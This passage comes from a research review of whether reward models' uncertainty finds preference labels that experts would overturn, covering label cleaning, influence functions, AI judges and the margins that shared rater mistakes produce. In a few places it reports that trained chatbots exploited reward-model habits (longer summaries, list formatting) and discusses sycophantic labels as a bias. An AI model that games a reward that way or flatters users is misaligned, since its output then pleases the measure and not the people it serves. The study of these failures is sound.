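Candès and colleagues tested it with these settings on GPT-4o's labels for misinformation. It needed 18% fewer expert labels and kept the error to 3.8% or less in 95% of trials. Fixed thresholds were less reliable. Accepting every label with a stated uncertainty below 10% left 7.1% of the labels wrong. A 5% threshold left almost no errors but reduced the number of expert labels by less than 3%.

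In the 10,000-pair example, relabelling the uncertain tenth would leave about 900 labels that experts would overturn, or 9% of the dataset. To reach 5%, experts would have to relabel about 4,000 more pairs if the overturn rate among the remaining pairs stayed at 10%, and somewhat more to allow for error in the pilot estimate. About half the dataset would then need expert labels, even though the model's uncertainty did help predict overturns.

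The guarantee counts a label as wrong if it differs from what the expert would have chosen. If a single expert errs on 11% of pairs, a dataset that differs from that expert's labels on 5% of pairs could be wrong on as many as 16%. *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (2025) describes the guarantee as applying to the dataset as a whole, so it would allow 500 wrong labels in a dataset of 10,000 pairs, and those could all be about medicine.

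## Whether reward models are less certain where experts overturn the label

We found no study that compares a reward model's uncertainty on labels that experts overturn with its uncertainty on labels they uphold. Jha had expert and crowd labels for the same MultiPref pairs but tested only AI judges. The available evidence is indirect because each study used a substitute for expert labels, such as disagreement among raters, a benchmark's answer key or another AI model.

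### Pairs that divide the raters

Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models recognise the pairs on which people disagree. Disagreement among raters therefore stands in here for an expert overturning the label. They trained models on MultiPref and HelpSteer2 and tested them on 500 held-out pairs from each. One HelpSteer2 model was trained to predict the 1-to-5 scores that raters gave each answer. Its predictions for the two answers in a pair differed on average by the following amounts.

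| Held-out pairs | Average difference |
|---|---|
| Raters agreed on a winner | 1.57 |
| Raters disagreed | 1.22 |
| Raters disagreed, with strong preferences on both sides | 1.34 |
| Most raters called a tie | 0.86 |

The model favoured one answer almost as strongly when raters were sharply divided as when they agreed.

The researchers also measured how well a small margin identified the sharply divided pairs. Standard reward models had an AUROC of 0.44 to 0.46 on MultiPref and 0.48 to 0.49 on HelpSteer2, slightly worse than guessing. Two much larger public models scored 0.49 and 0.40 on MultiPref. These figures probably fall below 0.5 because pairs that raters agree are equal also have small margins, so a small margin could indicate either a tie or a dispute. Training on every rater's label instead of the majority vote reduced the margins on agreed pairs as well as disputed ones, and didn't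 help identify disputes.

Zhang and colleagues instead used a model that outputs an average and a standard deviation for each answer's score, so the difference between two answers' scores has a range of likely values. A difference of less than 0.5 in either direction counts as a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a strong one. Training adjusts the model to match the share of raters who gave each label. If two answers have the same average score and the difference between them has a standard deviation of 0.3, the model predicts that 90% of raters will call a tie. If the standard deviation is 2, it predicts 20% ties and 45% strong preferences, with the strong preferences split equally between the two answers.

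This raised the AUROC on MultiPref from 0.458 to 0.615, and the model predicted raters' choices as accurately as before. On HelpSteer2, a related model that predicts the distribution of raters' scores reached 0.648, also a gain of about 0.16. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) develops the approach further on four datasets, again using disagreement among raters as the signal.

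A model could identify disputes well and still miss every label that experts would overturn. Most disputes in these datasets involved length, format or taste, and in MultiPref, both experts disagreed with both crowd raters in only a few disputes. In a dataset with only crowd labels, a mistake that every rater makes doesn't appear as a dispute.

### Benchmark labels and an AI judge

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, used benchmark labels instead of experts. Their reward model reads both answers together and outputs the difference in quality directly. It measures uncertainty with a method called a spectral-normalised Gaussian process, which estimates how far a new pair is from the training data:

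u = √(1 + λφᵀΣφ)

Here φ is the model's numerical representation of the pair, and λ sets the scale. The matrix Σ, calculated in one more pass through the data after training, makes u small for pairs that resemble many training pairs and larger for unfamiliar ones. The model divides its predicted difference by u, so unfamiliar pairs get smaller margins.

The researchers trained the model on 6,766 human-labelled pairs from HelpSteer2 and tested it on two public benchmarks, RewardBench (2,985 pairs) and RM-Bench (11,943 pairs). On both, the model was less accurate when it was more uncertain. The p-values, below 10⁻²⁹ and 10⁻¹³⁶, rule out chance but don't measure how strong the relationship is. With this many pairs, a correlation of about −0.2 would be enough to produce them.

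The researchers then sent the most uncertain pairs to DeepSeek-R1, a language model that reasons before it chooses. The table shows accuracy when they sent 42.5% of the RewardBench pairs and 44.1% of the RM-Bench pairs.

| Who judges the pairs | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 87.3% | 68.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 judges a random selection | 89.1% | 77.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 judges the most uncertain | 91.6% | 81.9% |
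| DeepSeek-R1 judges all | 92.3% | 88.1% |

Sending the uncertain pairs achieved 86% of the possible gain on RewardBench and 69% on RM-Bench, so the uncertainty scores helped locate errors. But they helped less where the reward model's errors followed a pattern. In RM-Bench's hard comparisons, the worse answer has the more attractive style, and the reward model alone was right only 44.9% of the time. Sending the uncertain pairs to DeepSeek-R1 achieved 60% of the possible gain on these comparisons, against 94% on the easy ones, where style favours the better answer. A random selection also did worse on the hard comparisons, but the difference was smaller (42% against 56%). One would expect this if the model had learned a preference for style and was fairly confident in it, though the study doesn't show that this preference came from the raters.

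Some of the overall gain may come from recognising difficult subjects. The reward model was right on only 54% of programming comparisons and 60% of mathematical ones, and sending the uncertain pairs to DeepSeek-R1 raised both figures by 24 percentage points. In safety, where the reward model was already right 91% of the time, the gain was less than two points.

An AI judge can score better on a benchmark without making the same corrections as an expert. Jha found that, on the MultiPref pairs where the experts' label differed from the crowd's, all three judges matched the crowd more often than they matched the experts. One judge matched the crowd on 46.3% of these pairs and the experts on 34.0%.

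Other attempts to use uncertainty on human labels have had mixed results. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (2026) tested an AI judge on ChaosNLI, a dataset in which many crowd raters judged how pairs of sentences relate. The judge's stated confidence averaged above 90 out of 100, but neither that nor the spread of its predictions tracked its errors. For the same number of additional human labels, an estimate of epistemic uncertainty removed 15.0 units of error, compared with 8.2 for the spread of predictions. However, a simple rule based on how many labels each item already had did as well as the epistemic estimate.

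*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) trained reward models for control tasks instead of chatbots. Choosing uncertain pairs to label often helped when the labels were artificial and followed a known rule, but with real crowd labels, no method did better this way than by choosing pairs at random. The paper suggests that the crowd's labels may have mixed several preferences.

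### Reward models that correct their own training labels

Developers have also used reward models to decide which human labels are wrong. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on the same crowd labels from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of chatbot conversations, varying only the training order. For each pair of answers, they averaged the ten models' margins, each calculated as the score of the answer the crowd chose minus the score of the other. The average was negative for about 25% of the training pairs, even though the models had trained on those labels.

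GPT-4 labelled a set of held-out pairs in place of an expert. It agreed with the crowd label on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest average margins, 54.4% of pairs with average margins near zero, and 16.4% of the 500 pairs with the lowest.

This seems to be only limited evidence that uncertainty identifies wrong labels, because the models weren't uncertain about most of the labels that GPT-4 reversed. Wang and colleagues give an example from each part of the range.

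| User's request | Average margin for the crowd's choice | Standard deviation across ten models | Implied chance that the crowd's choice is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to study for a test | −5.86 | 0.75 | 0.3% |
| Help with a running routine | 0.003 | 0.22 | 50% |
| A singer's home address | 9.16 | 0.99 | 99.99% |

In the first example, the models were almost certain that the crowd was wrong. The standard deviation was generally higher at both ends of the range than in the middle, so it was high both where GPT-4 nearly always upheld the crowd label and where it usually reversed it. It would therefore be a poor way to tell these cases apart, whereas the models' confident preference for the other answer was the useful signal.

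Reward models trained only on the 20% of the data with the lowest margins did worse than guessing on held-out pairs. Models trained on the same data with the labels reversed did much better. But if the held-out labels come from the same crowd, this improvement shows that the reversed labels better match the crowd's usual preferences, which may still be wrong.

*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that starts with labels from a language model and adds human labels where a reward model's margins suggest mistakes. To test it, the researchers first trained a reward model on all the original human labels in two datasets. They then reversed every label that the model's margin contradicted, which was 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR, the Reddit summaries from Stiennon and colleagues' project. They treated the resulting labels as the ground truth in all their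 experiments.

As evidence that the reversals helped, they trained chatbots on both versions of the labels and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare the answers with a baseline's. The reversals raised the win rate from 51.0% to 55.7% on HH-RLHF, but only from 59.4% to 60.2% on TL;DR. With 4,000 test prompts, the TL;DR difference could easily be chance.

RLTHF matched this ground truth on 89.6% of HH-RLHF test pairs after adding human labels for 6% of the data. That would greatly reduce human labelling if the ground truth were right, but a reward model's margins determined both the ground truth and the method's corrections, so some of the agreement may come from shared mistakes.

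### How cleaning can make labels worse

A model used to check the labels it was trained on can only find those that conflict with what it learned from the rest. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 similar pairs in which the longer answer is wrong, and raters choose the longer answer on 800 of them. The reward model learns to favour the longer answer, so its margin contradicts the other 200 labels, which are correct. Reversing those 200 makes all 1,000 labels wrong. A new model trained on the cleaned data will favour the longer answer with more confidence, and it will score 100% if the developers test it on labels cleaned in the same way.

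If most raters had chosen correctly, the same procedure would have fixed the labels. The model cannot distinguish correct majorities from mistaken ones without information from outside the dataset.

In RLTHF, the reward model's accuracy on HH-RLHF stayed between 73.5% and 75.7% for five rounds of correction without new human labels, but rose to 87.7% when every round included them. The labels being corrected came from an AI instead of a crowd, but correcting crowd labels poses the same difficulty.

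### Finding biased labels with a small trusted set

Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, brought in outside information with a small set of trusted pairs. An influence function estimates how the model's penalty on the trusted set would change if one training pair counted slightly more:

influence of pair i = −g_valᵀ H⁻¹ gᵢ

The gradient gᵢ describes how the penalty on the training pair changes with the model's parameters, and g_val is the corresponding gradient for the trusted set. H contains the second derivatives of the training penalty, which describe how strongly the rest of the data constrains the parameters. If the influence is positive, giving the pair more weight would make the model worse on the trusted set, so the pair's label is suspect.

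The researchers planted biased labels among 15,000 pairs from HH-RLHF. In one experiment, they reversed 6.56% of the labels to favour the longer answer, and in another, 4.17% to favour the more sycophantic answer, which flatters or agrees with the user. The trusted sets contained 2,629 pairs in which people had chosen the shorter answer and 171 in which they had chosen the less sycophantic one. Both experiments used the original crowd labels in place of expert labels. The table shows the AUROC for finding the reversed labels.

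| Method | Length bias | Sycophancy bias |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 0.800 | 0.711 |
| Low probability for the labelled winner | 0.616 | 0.585 |
| Predicted probability close to 50% | 0.589 | 0.533 |

The last row is the closest evidence to a test of whether a reward model is less certain about labels that should be overturned. The model was only slightly less certain about them. To find 80% of the roughly 980 labels with length bias, a reviewer would have to read about 10,100 of the 15,000 pairs in order of uncertainty, compared with 12,000 in random order and 5,500 in order of influence. The model had trained on the reversed labels four times, which may have made it more confident in them than it would be on new pairs.

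The influence method depends on having the right trusted pairs. It worked with as few as 50, but its AUROC for length bias fell to 0.620 when the pairs came from HelpSteer2 instead of HH-RLHF. The researchers also had to know which bias to look for. After they reversed the 9.84% of labels with the most harmful influence, the model's accuracy rose from 50% to 64% on pairs where people had chosen the shorter answer, but fell from 45% to 38% on pairs where people had chosen the longer one.

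Min and colleagues also applied the method to the original labels and had people review the results. The reviewers judged 47 of the 100 pairs with the most harmful influence to be mislabelled, compared with 13 in a random sample of 100.

The random sample also casts doubt on RLTHF's ground truth. If about 13% of HH-RLHF labels are wrong, reversing 25% of them must have changed many that were correct or that reviewers would have called ties. For TL;DR, the earlier correction for expert error put the hired raters' error rate at about 10%, half the share that RLTHF reversed. Both estimates are rough, but they suggest that about half of the reversals weren't justified.

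In a simulation, Min and colleagues used influence functions to move a non-expert's labels closer to an expert's. The expert, Alice, and the non-expert, Bob, were formulas that combined HelpSteer2 ratings for correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Alice's formula gave the most weight to correctness and a negative weight to verbosity. Bob's used different weights and matched Alice's labels on about 73% of pairs. Bob's formula labelled 8,218 pairs and Alice's labelled 432. The researchers calculated which of Bob's labels made the reward model worse at predicting Alice's, then adjusted Bob's weights to avoid such labels. Agreement between the two formulas rose by 15.8%.

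This shows that a few expert labels can reveal different priorities. But Bob and Alice worked from the same correctness ratings, so he never missed an error that she noticed. Real crowd raters often miss errors that experts notice, and changing the raters' priorities wouldn't help them find an invented drug interaction, for example.

### Why a shared mistake can look certain

Suppose a share q of raters prefers answer B on a certain kind of pair. If the reward model gives B a probability p, its average penalty is −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p). The penalty is lowest when p equals q, so a well-trained model learns a margin of ln(q/(1 − q)) in favour of B. The formula is the same whether B is right or wrong. If developers first combine five raters' votes into a majority label, the model learns from the majority's choices and the margin grows.

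| Raters who prefer B | Margin from individual labels | Margin from majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 2.79 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 6.76 |

If raters split evenly, the margin is zero and the model is as uncertain as it can be. If eight in ten prefer the wrong answer, the margin is 1.39, the same as when eight in ten prefer the right one. Using the majority vote as the label makes the model more confident, whether the majority is right or wrong.

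Random labelling mistakes, like the reversed MultiPref labels in the earlier example, shrink the margin between a reward model's scores for two responses but usually don't change which one it ranks higher. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) reversed labels at random in four datasets. With 30% reversed, reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their original accuracy, while their predicted probabilities moved towards 50%. Mistakes that annotators share, by contrast, can make a model wrong without making it less certain.

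Training several models doesn't solve this if they all learn from the same raters. Each model in the ensemble will learn a margin of about 1.39 in favor of the wrong answer, so their margins will differ little. Training each model on a different random subset of the data won't help much either, because the mistake is in every subset. The models would be more likely to disagree if some learned from crowd labels and others from expert labels.

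Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found such shared errors even in unusually varied ensembles. They trained five language models from scratch with different random starting points and turned each into several reward models. The reward models had similar accuracy on held-out labels but often disagreed about new answers. Two reward models built on different language models disagreed about which of 16 answers was best more than half the time.

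They still shared some weaknesses. The researchers trained chatbots and summarisers to score well with the ensemble and found five habits that the individual reward models also rewarded. For example, summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied longer passages. In the human labels, the preferred summaries were only slightly longer than the rejected ones, so training had greatly exaggerated a small preference. About half of the chatbot answers were written as lists after training, compared with about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers in the original data. The raters had shown no preference for lists, so this error came from the way the reward models generalised. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles measure uncertainty well for close choices but underestimate it for answers unlike the training data.

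The distance-based measure that Xu and colleagues used is meant to address that problem, but it can't detect a mistake that is common in the training data. The matrix Σ depends on the training pairs and how confident the model is about each one, but not on which answer it scores higher. If someone reversed every label, the model could learn to rank every pair the wrong way round without any change in u.

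### When crowd mistakes do raise uncertainty

Reward models may also be less certain where experts overturn labels, because specialist subjects may be rare in the training data and lay raters are more likely to make mistakes on them. Xu and colleagues found higher uncertainty on both benchmarks than on HelpSteer2, the model's training dataset. A reward model could therefore be uncertain about a question on drug interactions because its training data contained few such questions, and experts could overturn the label because the raters didn't know the answer. Uncertainty would then help to find wrong labels even though the raters' mistakes didn't cause it.

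A distance-based uncertainty measure is less likely to flag a mistake specific to one subject, because the reward model needs enough examples to learn the mistake, and by then the subject is no longer unfamiliar. But a general preference, such as one for longer answers, could carry over to a subject the model has hardly seen, and the measure might flag the error there.

Raters who can't tell which answer is right may also guess, which brings the margin close to zero. In Wu and Aji's experiment, the crowd's accuracy ratings barely distinguished short correct answers from short answers with major errors. The difference corresponds to a margin of only 0.05, so a reward model trained on those judgements would have been very uncertain.

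Even the preferences that lay raters share may be weaker than the eight-in-ten example. Based on the same crowd's overall ratings, a long answer with several major errors had a 58% chance of beating a short correct one, a margin of 0.32. General readers chose the prompted AI's fiction 57% of the time, a margin of 0.28. A reward model that learned only these averages would be wrong without being very confident. However, the averages cover many answers, so the preference could be much stronger for some kinds of pair, and majority voting would increase the margins.

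How well a reward model's uncertainty predicts which labels experts will overturn depends on how often raters guess and how often they share a mistake. Suppose experts check one crowd label on each of 1,000 pairs and are always right, and the reward model has learned exactly how raters choose.

| How raters choose | Pairs | Size of the margin | Labels overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half choose each answer | 200 | 0 | 100 |
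| Eight in ten choose the better answer | 600 | 1.39 | 120 |
| Eight in ten choose the worse answer | 200 | 1.39 | 160 |

A small margin predicts the overturned labels with an AUROC of only 0.55. If there were no shared mistakes and the last 200 pairs belonged in the second row, the AUROC would rise to 0.62. It would still be far from 1 because most of the overturned labels would be occasional slips on pairs that raters usually get right, and nothing about the pair shows which rater slipped. If the last 200 pairs were instead the only ones from an unfamiliar subject, a distance-based measure that flagged all of them would have an AUROC of 0.68.

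### A direct test with existing data

MultiPref already has the labels for a direct test. Researchers could train reward models on the crowd labels alone, holding out a different fifth of the prompts each time, so that every pair is scored by a model that hasn't seen its prompt. They could then use AUROC to measure how well the models' uncertainty separates the roughly 265 pairs where both experts opposed both crowd raters from the roughly 2,000 where all four agreed. With samples of this size, chance would typically shift the AUROC by no more than about 0.04.

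Restricting the test to pairs on which the two crowd raters agreed would exclude many pairs where the raters were guessing. That would make it a harder test of whether uncertainty can reveal shared mistakes, and the AUROC might well be lower than across the whole dataset. Many of MultiPref's prompts need little expertise, so the result might not hold for medicine or law.
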